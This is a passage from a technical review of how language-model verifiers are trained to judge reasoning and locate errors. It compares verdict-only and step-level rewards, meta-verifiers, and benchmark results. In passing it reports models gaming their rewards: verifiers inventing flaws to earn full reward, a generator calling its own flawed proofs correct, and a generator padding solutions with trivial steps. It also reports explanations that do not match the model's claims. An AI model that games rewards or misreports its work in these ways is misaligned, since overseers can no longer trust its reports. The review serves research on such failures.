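The effect can also depend on what the model checks. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 56.0% to 77.7%. When it judged its own full AIME solutions, its score rose only from 91.8 to 93.8. Averaged over mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following, the same score fell from 83.3 to 77.0.

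Reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks instead raised that average to 91.1. Those tasks give a model more practice at verification because it has to keep checking what its tools return. The average again covers the model's verdicts on its own solutions, and those solutions changed as it learned.

Practice at solving problems can change how a model checks its work without making it a better checker. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning on tiny models that multiply numbers and check their own steps. After training, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Training could make them more lenient in this way by adjusting a few parameters in the last layer.

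These results are compatible with the gain that Feng and colleagues saw in a base model, but they count against the idea that models keep getting better at checking as they get better at solving. They also fit a more sceptical view, in which learning to solve problems never teaches a model to locate errors and the early gain came from formatting.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The control experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues can't distinguish between these views, because both predict no gain for a model that already reasons well. The useful test would train one copy of a base model to solve problems and a second copy only to follow the answer format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a suitable reward for the second copy, which is 1 whenever a program can extract a final answer, right or wrong.

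Researchers could first teach a base model the format for reporting errors, using examples whose step labels are random. They could then train one copy to solve problems and another with the format-only reward, and repeat both runs from a model that already reasons well. The two views predict:

| Starting model | If solving teaches localisation early, then stops | If solving never teaches localisation |
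|---|---|---|
| Base model | The solver pulls ahead of the format-only copy, then levels off while its solving still improves | The two copies stay level |
| Model that already reasons well | The two copies stay level | The two copies stay level |

The researchers would need to test both copies every few dozen updates, since most of the change may happen in the first 80. Each time, they should report the share of readable answers, the share of flawed traces rejected, and how often the verifier names the right step in the traces it rejects. It would be hard to attribute a rise in the last figure to formatting or a stricter standard if it were measured on a fixed set of traces for which the verifier gave readable answers both before and after training.

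A generous token limit would keep the solver from earning reward just by writing less. Several training runs per copy would show whether differences of a few points are real. If the solver that started from the base model kept improving at localisation throughout training, neither view would be right. The flat result for Qwen3-4B would then need another explanation, such as its short responses or its 500 updates.

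## Correct verdicts with wrong error reports

A verifier rewarded only for its verdict gets the same reward for rejecting a flawed solution because of an invented error as for finding the real one. How much this matters depends on how often correct verdicts come with wrong error reports, and on whether rewarding accurate reports as well improves training. DeepSeekMath-V2 tried both kinds of reward on the same verifier.

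### Full reward for an invented flaw

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiad-style contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of mistakes. Experts then scored a random sample, and the verifier had to list the issues in each proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier's first reward depended on the format and the accuracy of the score, but not on which issues it listed. Shao and colleagues call this a "critical vulnerability", because the verifier can predict a flawed proof's score correctly, invent the issues, and still receive the full reward.

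To close the gap, they trained a meta-verifier in three stages:

1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Experts read its reports and graded each one 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the reported issues were real and justified the score.
3. Reinforcement learning taught another model to predict these grades. It lists the problems it finds in a report before it gives a grade.

The meta-verifier's grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

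R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the format, R_score is the reward for an accurate score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade.

Here is how the change would affect the four readings of Tim's solution from the start of the report, if the meta-verifier graded them correctly:

| Response | Error reported | Score reward | Combined reward | Advantage with score reward | Advantage with combined reward |
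|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 ignores "each" | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | Step 5 subtracts wrongly | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | None | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | None | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Training now discourages response B as strongly as it discourages accepting the flawed solution. But because the rewards are multiplied, a correct verdict gets no reward unless the response also names a real error. If none of the four responses had named one, all the rewards would be zero and the verifier would learn nothing from the group. The method therefore needs a verifier that already finds some real errors.

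### What the higher grades measure

With the combined reward, the average grade of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. This is hard to explain if accurate scores depend on good reports.

However, these grades came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward. A verifier trained this way could learn to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are more accurate. Shao and colleagues give no expert grades for the reports before and after the change.

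The starting grade of 0.85 is also surprisingly high, given the reward's critical vulnerability. It could mean that 15% of the reports were worthless, or that 30% were half right. Either way, most reports were good after training on scores alone. But the verifier had already learned mathematical reasoning before this training, and there is no grade for its reports from that stage, so the result doesn't show that the score reward taught it to write good reports.

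An average over all proofs may also hide weaker performance on flawed ones. Reports on sound proofs should be easy to get right, because a verifier that correctly gives a proof a score of 1 is unlikely to report invented errors. If half the proofs were sound and all of their reports earned full marks, the average for flawed proofs would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

A high grade doesn't mean that the verifier found the first error, either, because the meta-verifier checks only the issues that the report mentions. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, states this limit explicitly in a similar prompt. The prompt tells the model to ignore everything that the report considers correct, and adds that accepting a wrong step is not an error in the report's statements. A verifier could miss the mistake in step 3 of a proof, describe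 a real one in step 8 and still get full marks.

Shao and colleagues also used the reports to label new proofs, so their accuracy matters beyond the reward. The verifier grades each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a problem. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no report of a problem passes, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are discarded or go to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. Invented flaws that got past the meta-verifier could give a proof the wrong label, and the next verifier would be trained on it.

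They rewarded the generator for accurate reports too. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. The assessment again had to give the right score and identify real issues. A generator that writes a worthless proof therefore gets 0.24 for accurately describing the flaws and nothing for claiming the proof is correct.

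The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues report that it usually identified the real issues in proofs it couldn't complete. This is encouraging, but it left only four problems without a full solution across the three competitions they describe, and that is a small sample. The results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

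*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the idea to images. A verifier that rejects an image must explain why, and a meta-verifier rewards it for pointing out a real problem.

### Right rejections of 888 difficult proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* grades error reports against experts' notes, so it doesn't rely on a meta-verifier judging them unaided. Its verification test has 888 proofs written by models, each with an expert's verdict and notes on the errors. Eleven models each judged every proof four times. The researchers first scored only the verdicts, then had gpt-oss-120b compare each full report with the expert's notes. It agreed with people on this task 96.7% of the time.

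The table shows four of the models and the average of all eleven. The last column divides the third figure by the second, which gives the average credit for a correct rejection:

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs when the report counts | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
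| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |
| Average of all eleven | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.2% | 0.79 |

Taking the report into account lowered the score on flawed proofs by an average of 12.3 points. If every report were either right or wrong, about one correct rejection in five would have had a wrong report.

The true proportion of faulty reports is probably higher. The grading scheme gives 0.5 to a report that rejects a flawed proof but misses its fatal error, and the published scores appear to be averages of these grades, because some of them can't come from a whole number of successes. If they are averages, a correct rejection loses at most half a point, so an average loss of 0.21 means that at least 43% of correct rejections got less than full marks. At most 43% missed the fatal error, and the share could be lower because some reports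 may have lost only a quarter of a point for a smaller mismatch.

The researchers removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so wrong reports should be rarer on ordinary proofs than in these figures. The eleven models are also general-purpose, so the results show that right verdicts and wrong reports often occur together, but not that verdict-only training causes this.

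Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only about half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but its error reports were much better. It may have rejected only the proofs with obvious flaws, which are easier to describe. GPT-5.5 found more errors but was also very strict. In one analysis, it wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them for issues such as conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. A verifier this strict will sometimes reject a flawed proof because of a harmless omission and get credit for the right verdict.

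### Why a right verdict is weak evidence

A verifier has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can easily be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a task with many possible answers to a task with only two. Models solving problems from the MATH-500 benchmark very rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. When models chose the better of two responses to a user's request, the right choice often came with a flawed explanation. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained for the task.

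The paper's explanation is that a mathematical problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. This helps explain why outcome rewards may work better for generators than for verifiers. The contrast is weaker on hard problems, where *Right Is Not Enough* found unsound reasoning behind half of the right answers. The rates for flawed explanations may also be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each explanation by its similarity to a human-written one, so a valid reason that the person hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw.

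In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a right choice with a wrong explanation "spurious correctness". When other models learned from a judge's choices, how closely the judge's explanations matched reference explanations strongly predicted the results, even after controlling for the accuracy of its choices. If verifiers behave the same way, one that is often right for the wrong reasons will be less useful for training other models than the accuracy of its verdicts suggests.

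*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the same problem much as Shao and colleagues did. Its reward multiplies two scores, one for choosing correctly and one for how well the judge's reasons match people's reasons.

### A direct comparison of two rewards

*AdvancedMathBench* contains the most direct test of whether it helps to reward the report. The researchers trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a verifier, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with gpt-oss-120b's grade for the whole report. They then made three more changes to the version with the graded reports. All the results are for 94 held-out proofs:

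| Version | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 | 0.85 |
| Reward for the whole report | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | 1.00 |
| The same, with more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | 1.01 |
| The same, with more sound proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | 1.63 |
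| The same, accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass it | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 | 1.86 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, and d′, as before, measures how well a verifier tells right from wrong, separately from how strict it is.

Rewarding only the verdict gained 4.9 points. Much of that gain came from rejecting more proofs, both correct and flawed, so d′ rose only slightly. Rewarding the whole report added another 2.6 points, for a total of 7.5, and improved both percentages.

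A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If about half of the 94 proofs are flawed, the standard error of the share rejected is roughly 7 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both verifiers judged the same proofs, but the researchers give only one result for each reward.

They scored only the verdicts in this experiment, so the result suggests that rewarding the report may improve verdicts but doesn't show whether the reports improved. Shao and colleagues, in contrast, found that the reports' grades improved but the verdicts didn't change. Neither study measured how often the verifier named the first wrong step before and after training began to reward its reports.

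The training data made a bigger difference than the reward. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which pushed the verifier towards rejection. To balance them, the researchers had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that two strong models accepted. Adding these repaired proofs raised F1 by 12.7 points.

Rewarding the whole report also loses the main advantage of verdict-only training, because gpt-oss-120b needs an expert's notes on every proof. The researchers used about 2,000 such annotations. Shao and colleagues had experts grade a sample of reports, and their meta-verifier then worked without notes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rewarded both steps and verdicts in LeanPRM but did not train a verdict-only version for comparison.

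### Good provers are strict markers

The same benchmark shows how the ability to write proofs relates to the ability to check them. The researchers took 31 problems from the level of doctoral qualifying exams and compared each model's success at proving them with its judgements of 91 proofs of the same problems. Across the eleven models, the rank correlations with success at proving were:

| Measure of checking, with the report counted | Correlation |
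|---|---|
| Score on flawed proofs | 0.784 |
| Score on sound proofs | −0.492 |
| F1 | 0.214 |

With eleven models, a correlation must be above about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the first one meets that threshold. Better provers scored higher on flawed proofs, but they also tended to reject more sound ones, which would explain why their overall F1 was hardly any better. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort had the best record at proving these problems but accepted only 53% of the sound proofs.

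Avoiding a kind of mistake is evidently a different skill from noticing it in someone else's proof. Reasoning or structural mistakes, such as unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments, accounted for only 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, and the most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong approach. But when GPT-5.5 judged other models' work, 99 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted contained reasoning or structural mistakes.

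### The case for step labels

Some researchers doubt that verdicts alone can teach a verifier where errors are. *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that a label of "correct" or "wrong" doesn't help a model understand why a solution fails, and adds written critiques to the training data. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption behind *RL Tango* that a model trained on verdicts will "implicitly become a stepwise judge". They trained their verifier, StepWiser, on step labels instead and report a much higher score on ProcessBench.

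StepWiser reads the problem, the steps so far and one new step. It writes a check of the new step, judges the step, and receives a reward of 1 if its judgement matches a label derived from rollouts. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts from each step and tried three rules for turning the rollouts' success rates into labels.

The two traces used earlier to explain step values show how the rules differ. In Tim's solution, the wrong third step lowers the generator's chance of success from 0.75 to 0.10. In the sum of fractions, the valid choice of a common denominator lowers that chance from 0.80 to 0.40.

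| A step is good if | Tim's wrong step | The sound step | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rollout succeeds | Good, 81% of the time | Good | 53.8 |
| Its value is more than 0.7 times the value before it | Bad | Bad | 60.5 |
| Vₜ + 0.8 × Δₜ is above zero | Bad | Good | 61.9 |

In the last rule, Δₜ is the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. For Tim's step, that chance falls from 0.996 to 0.344, so the total is 0.10 − 0.52 = −0.42. For the common denominator, it falls only from 0.998 to 0.870, so the total is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A generator with several attempts is still likely to succeed after a step that lowers its chance on each attempt, as long as that chance doesn't become very low. This rule labels both steps correctly and produced the best verifier, although no rule based on rollouts can label every step correctly.

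*RL Tango*'s verifier scored 43.9, which is 18 points lower. Xiong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that step labels provide a richer signal than outcomes. However, the two verifiers differ in much more than their rewards:

| | StepWiser | *RL Tango* verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Match with rollout labels for steps | Verdict and format |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further trained to divide its solutions into coherent steps | Qwen2.5-7B base model |
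| Training problems | 40,000 from NuminaMath | 455,000 from Eurus-2 |
| What it reads at once | One new step and those before it | The whole solution |
| Protection against class collapse | Equal numbers of good and bad steps | Extra weight for the rarer outcome |

Xiong and colleagues' results table lists the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model for *RL Tango*'s verifier, but the verifier started from the base version. The verifier's scores in the table are all identical to those *RL Tango* published, so Xiong and colleagues probably copied them and didn't run the verifier again.

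The scoring also differs. Xiong and colleagues grouped the traces by whether the final answer was right, rather than by whether the reasoning was sound, so the 521 traces that reach a right answer through a wrong step are in the same group as the sound ones. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered StepWiser's score.

One design choice unrelated to the source of the labels had an effect almost as large as the gap. When Xiong and colleagues left good steps in the majority, their verifiers scored 12 to 14 points lower:

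| Labelling rule | Balanced data | Unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 53.8 | 40.0 |
| Ratio of values | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| Value plus change | 61.9 | 49.4 |

The verifier in the top row learned from step labels but still scored below *RL Tango*'s when trained on unbalanced data. It had learned to call most steps correct, so it did well on traces with right answers and missed most of the errors in traces with wrong answers. Having the verifier write out its reasoning mattered about as much as balancing the data. With the ratio rule and balanced data, a version that gave its judgement without reasoning scored 47.9 instead of 60.5.

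Comparisons between separate studies can also favour verdict-only training. The two verifiers that Fan and colleagues trained on verdicts scored 77.7 and 85.2, well above StepWiser's 61.9. But they started from newer models that already scored over 60, so the gap doesn't show that verdicts are better than step labels. To find out which reward improves localisation more, researchers would have to apply both to the same starting model and the same traces. StepWiser's experiments don't include a version trained on verdicts.

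The step labels required no human annotators, but they took a lot of compute. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sampling the rollouts took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 5 days for the reinforcement learning.

### Choosing examples by verdict or by step

*ScalePRM* makes a closer comparison between verdicts and steps, although it uses them to select training examples and not as rewards. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, judging every step and giving a verdict. The researchers then kept one check per solution, using one of two methods:

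- Verdict-level selection finds the most common verdict and picks a random check that gives it.
- Step-level selection finds the most common judgement of each step and picks a random check that matches all of them.

Suppose that of 16 checks of Tim's solution, nine flag only step 3, three flag only step 5 and four flag nothing. The most common verdict is "incorrect", so verdict-level selection has a one-in-four chance of picking a check that flags step 5. Step-level selection always picks one that flags step 3. But if the 12 rejections were split evenly between steps 3 and 5, only six of the 16 checks would flag each step. Step-level selection would then pick a check that flags nothing, while verdict-level selection would still pick a rejection.

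Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct then learned to imitate the selected checks, either the judgements alone or the judgements with their explanations. These are its ProcessBench scores:

| How the checks were selected | Judgements only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A single check, no selection | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| By verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| By step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| A single check by a verifier that saw the answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

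Selecting by verdict brought most of the gain. Selecting by step added less than a point, and it did worse than verdict-level selection on some subsets. Without explanations, verdict-level selection scored 66.6 on OlympiadBench and step-level selection scored 64.5. With explanations, the scores on GSM8K were 69.5 and 67.6.

When a verifier is already good at locating errors, a check is more likely to be accurate if its verdict matches the majority verdict across the verifier's checks. This doesn't mean that verdicts alone can teach localisation, because the model learned by imitating examples that all contained step judgements from Qwen3-32B, whichever method selected them.

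The last row of the table shows how knowing the answer can make error reports worse. *ScalePRM* reports that a verifier that has seen the answer tends to mark flawed steps correct when the solution ends in the right answer and sound steps incorrect when it doesn't. A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers may have the same weakness.

*ScalePRM* also used the trained verifiers to reward a generator. The reward depended only on the verifier's final verdict, but the generator did better when the verifier explained its judgement of every step before giving that verdict. The generator's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 41.1% with these explanations, 34.0% when the verifier judged the steps without explaining, and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict.

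Using the step judgements directly had mixed results. The best method rewarded or penalised a step only if the verifier's judgement of it agreed with the verdict on the whole solution, and raised accuracy to 44.0%. The worst method added the share of approved steps to the reward. The generator learned to raise that share by splitting simple calculations into many trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

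### Correct information and the wrong words

A report can be wrong even when the model has the relevant information. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a short structured claim that a program can check. In one experiment, the models were given a piece of code and made claims about properties such as its running time.

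During training, the researchers attached a simple classifier to the model to predict the program's result from the model's activations on the explanation, which are the numbers it computes as it processes that text. Training also adjusted the model to make this prediction easier, which was meant to tie the explanation to the claim.

The classifier reached 98.6% accuracy, but the explanations were about the wrong code. For a program that sorts a list, the model correctly identified that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described adding up the numbers in a list and stated a different running time. The explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of the examples the researchers reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

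This result shows a limit of the information bound that Fan and colleagues proved for verdict-only training. The bound guarantees that a verifier's reasoning carries some information about the steps, but not that its explanations are true. In this experiment, the activations carried almost all the information the checker could report, yet the explanations were still useless to a reader.

The experiment is weak evidence about modern verifiers, however, because the models were the size of GPT-2 or smaller and the researchers used no reinforcement learning. They also deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, so it isn't surprising that the models wrote mismatched ones. The more informative result is that the extra objective couldn't correct this. Making it 10,000 times stronger left the text unchanged, because it acted only on the activations.

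"Unfaithful" here means only that the explanation and the claim describe different programs, not that the explanation misrepresents how the model reached its claim. The researchers did test how much the claim depends on the explanation, but on a simple artificial task. They replaced the activations for one explanation with those for another, which changed the claim in 73–89% of cases for models trained with the extra objective and 31% for a model trained without it. The model trained without it still made the right claim every time, so its explanation had little to do with its success.

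## What reliable localisation would require

The accuracy required of a verifier's error reports depends on how they are used. A verifier that is good enough to pick the best of eight solutions may still be useless as a training reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why. A verifier's errors average out over many cases when it ranks or filters existing behaviour. But when it supplies a training reward, training in effect searches for behaviour that the verifier scores wrongly, so a single rare kind of error can make the score useless.

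### The costliest error in each use

Verifiers of reasoning traces have three main uses:

| Use | Costliest error | Measure that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking among solutions | Accepting a flawed solution | Accuracy of the chosen solutions, compared with a random choice and a perfect one |
| Rewarding a generator | Any mistake the verifier makes reliably on one kind of trace | Gap between reward and true correctness on the generator's own traces, throughout training |
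| Directing a human checker | Missing an error in a trace that nobody will read again | Share of flawed traces passed, alongside the share of flags that point to a real first error |

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions, two of them sound, and the verifier picks at random among those it accepts. If its only mistake is rejecting one sound solution, it still picks the other sound one, but if its only mistake is accepting one flawed solution, it picks that one a third of the time. Where the error occurs within a flawed solution does not affect these outcomes, which may be why Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between picking good solutions and finding faulty steps.

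When a generator is trained against a verifier, the verifier's scattered mistakes mostly add noise, but the generator can learn to exploit a mistake that the verifier makes repeatedly. A fixed benchmark can't reveal this because its traces don't change in response to the verifier. If the reward depends on where the verifier locates an error, that position also matters.

A human checker can tolerate some false alarms and near misses, since they only add reading time. But if most flags are wrong, the checker will probably start to ignore them.

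### How small error rates add up

A verifier that judges every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it flags at least one step of a sound ten-step trace is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Whether a flag is worth reading then depends on how common flawed traces are. If the same verifier also flags 80% of flawed traces, then out of 1,000 traces:

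| Share of traces that are flawed | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Flagged traces that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 131 | 75% |
| 10% | 80 | 236 | 25% |
| 2% | 16 | 257 | 6% |

So a verifier that works well on a weak generator's solutions can be wrong most of the time on a strong one's.

False alarms also make the verifier report the wrong location. If the first real error is in step 7, the verifier will flag at least one of the six sound steps before it about 17% of the time. The problem grows with trace length, since the same 3% rate would flag 60% of sound traces with 30 steps and 95% of those with 100. To flag only 5% of sound ten-step traces, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

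A verifier's mistakes probably aren't independent. A verifier that misreads a problem may flag several steps in one trace and none in the next, so it would flag fewer sound traces than these figures suggest. Even so, the rates in current experiments are high. Xu and colleagues trained a model to imitate step judgements, then trained it with a verdict-only critique reward. It wrongly flagged about 15% of sound steps, which would mean flagging about 80% of sound ten-step traces if mistakes were independent.

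### Open-ended proofs

High ProcessBench scores don't carry over to the olympiad-style solutions in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models, some of which also have published ProcessBench scores:

| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 for the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General reasoning model | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained on step labels | 78.3 | 37.3 |
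| Llama-3.3-70B | General model | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 when it gave the error's position directly and 75.7 when it labelled every step. The next best was gpt-oss-120B, at 60.6 with the direct prompt.

The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human annotators caught the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning it.

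Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-20B label individual steps, raising its F1 from 59.7 at the lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at the highest. A majority vote over up to 16 attempts at the lowest setting made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through a proof in order, so several short attempts can't replace a longer one.

The test included six process reward models, which were trained to score steps, and 23 general-purpose models. The results show how hard the task is, but they are only indirect evidence about verdict-only training.

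Newer models do better on Hard2Verify, though the published scores measure different things. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested scored 81 to 86, but for verdicts alone. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, measured how many of the wrong steps a verifier finds. They used GPT-5.4 mini without any further training, in three stages:

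1. The model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
2. It checks each module by itself, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct.
3. It decides which objections are serious and matches them to steps of the original proof.

The researchers ran this eight times and treated a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The method found about 90% of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 mini found about as many when it read the original proofs eight times, but the rewritten proofs led to 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

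Counting every flag may suit an author who wants to check a paper before publication, but false alarms accumulate quickly. At the 3% rate in the earlier example, eight independent readings would flag 91% of sound ten-step traces.

Research mathematics is even harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors with either method.

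The stronger GPT-5.5 was also tested on 16 AI-written proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. A reported error counted only if both its location and the reason given were right. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with rewriting and 54% without, and in both cases about three quarters of the errors it reported were real. The difference is about three errors, so it is weak evidence that rewriting helps. Even with rewriting, GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the errors, which a referee would still have to find.

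### Making a verifier stricter

Reducing one type of failure (missed errors, false alarms or wrong locations) can increase another. Zhou and colleagues showed this by changing a verifier's activations while it wrote its check.

They had the verifier read each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They recorded its activations just before it began the paragraph about the wrong step, and subtracted the average for acceptances from the average for rejections. Adding this difference to the activations at paragraph breaks made the verifier stricter. A second adjustment, derived in the same way from sound solutions, made it more lenient.

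On ProcessBench's MATH subset, the strict adjustment reduced Qwen3-8B's missed errors by up to 33.3%, and the lenient one reduced its false alarms by up to 56.5%. Both figures come from the best of many settings, so they are probably optimistic. Each adjustment also tended to increase the other kind of mistake when applied to every solution.

The text of the checks changed too. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unadjusted verifier accepted this, while the stricter one redid the sum and got x + 59. Since the adjustment came before the paragraph, the verifier must have already leaned partly towards acceptance before it wrote the check meant to justify it. Training only on verdicts also risks producing checks that justify a verdict the verifier already leaned towards.

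To soften the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts whether a solution is correct and chooses the adjustment accordingly. They also skipped paragraph breaks where the activations already pointed the right way, because unnecessary changes can make the verifier name the wrong step. On Hard2Verify, they applied the method to FARE-20B, a verifier that its developers had fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples:

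| Version of FARE-20B | Flawed solutions with the first error located | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| Majority vote over eight checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
| Adjusted activations | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

The vote reduced false alarms but located no more errors, while the adjustment improved both. Some of this gain must come from the classifier, which provides a second check on the verifier's verdict. The best version still failed to locate the first error in more than 60% of flawed solutions.

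The adjustments and the classifier came from about 11,000 solutions with automatically generated step labels. Researchers could apply the same method to a verifier trained only on verdicts, but they would still need some step labels.

### Long records of agents at work

An AI agent's record can run to 200 steps, many of them neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 such records from software engineering, computer use and science. A step counts as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, changed something, and led away from a solution. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each record, and a third settled disagreements.

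None of the six general-purpose models in the test located the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software or computer-use records. The best results were 26.8%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3%, from GPT-5.5. These are GPT-5.5's results in all three areas, with the last row calculated from its published precision and recall:

| | Software engineering | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
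| Average steps in a flawed record | 28 | 35 | 12 |
| First mistake located exactly | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Located within three steps | 48.7% | 53.5% | 78.9% |
| Flawed records flagged | 82.0% | 97.8% | 78.9% |
| Correct records wrongly flagged | 55% | 80% | 11% |

Locating an error to within three steps would help a person debug an agent, but it is not precise enough for rewarding individual steps. The science records are much shorter, which helps to explain the better results. The annotators of those records also saw suggestions from language models, though they were told to check every step themselves. If the suggestions influenced the annotators, the labels may agree with the models too often.

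The researchers conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it, and cite F1 scores for detection of up to 88%. These are ordinary F1 scores, not ProcessBench's version, and a model that flags too many records can still score well. Three quarters of the computer-use records are flawed, so a verifier that flagged every record would score 85.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 87.2%. In software engineering, flagging everything would score 67.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 69.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the flawed software engineering records.

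The records also support Fan and colleagues' explanation for their weaker results on agents, which is that an agent's steps are only loosely linked to the outcome. Of the 2,518 records the team analysed, 343 ended in success despite a mistake, and 588 failed without any single decisive mistake. So in 37% of records, the outcome label would be misleading about whether there is a first mistake to find.

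Scout, the team's own verifier, avoids this problem because it learned from step labels. It started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the small models that Fan and colleagues trained on verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the correct labels, wrote an analysis of each training record, and Scout learned to imitate the analyses whose judgements matched those labels. Reinforcement learning followed, with 70% of the reward for step judgements and 30% for the verdict. The team included the verdict because otherwise a verifier that had not yet found any real mistakes would get no reward on flawed records.

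The researchers report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger general models, including in science, which was absent from its training. It also helped to choose among an agent's attempts at a task:

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

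Scout's lead over Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is only about five of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 77.4%, three tasks behind Scout out of 500. Scout chose the attempt it rated most likely to be correct, so these gains reflect its verdicts, not the steps it named. The team compared Scout before and after reinforcement learning, but both versions had learned from step labels, so it is unknown how much of its skill Scout could have learned from verdicts alone.

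### An agent that learns from its own criticism

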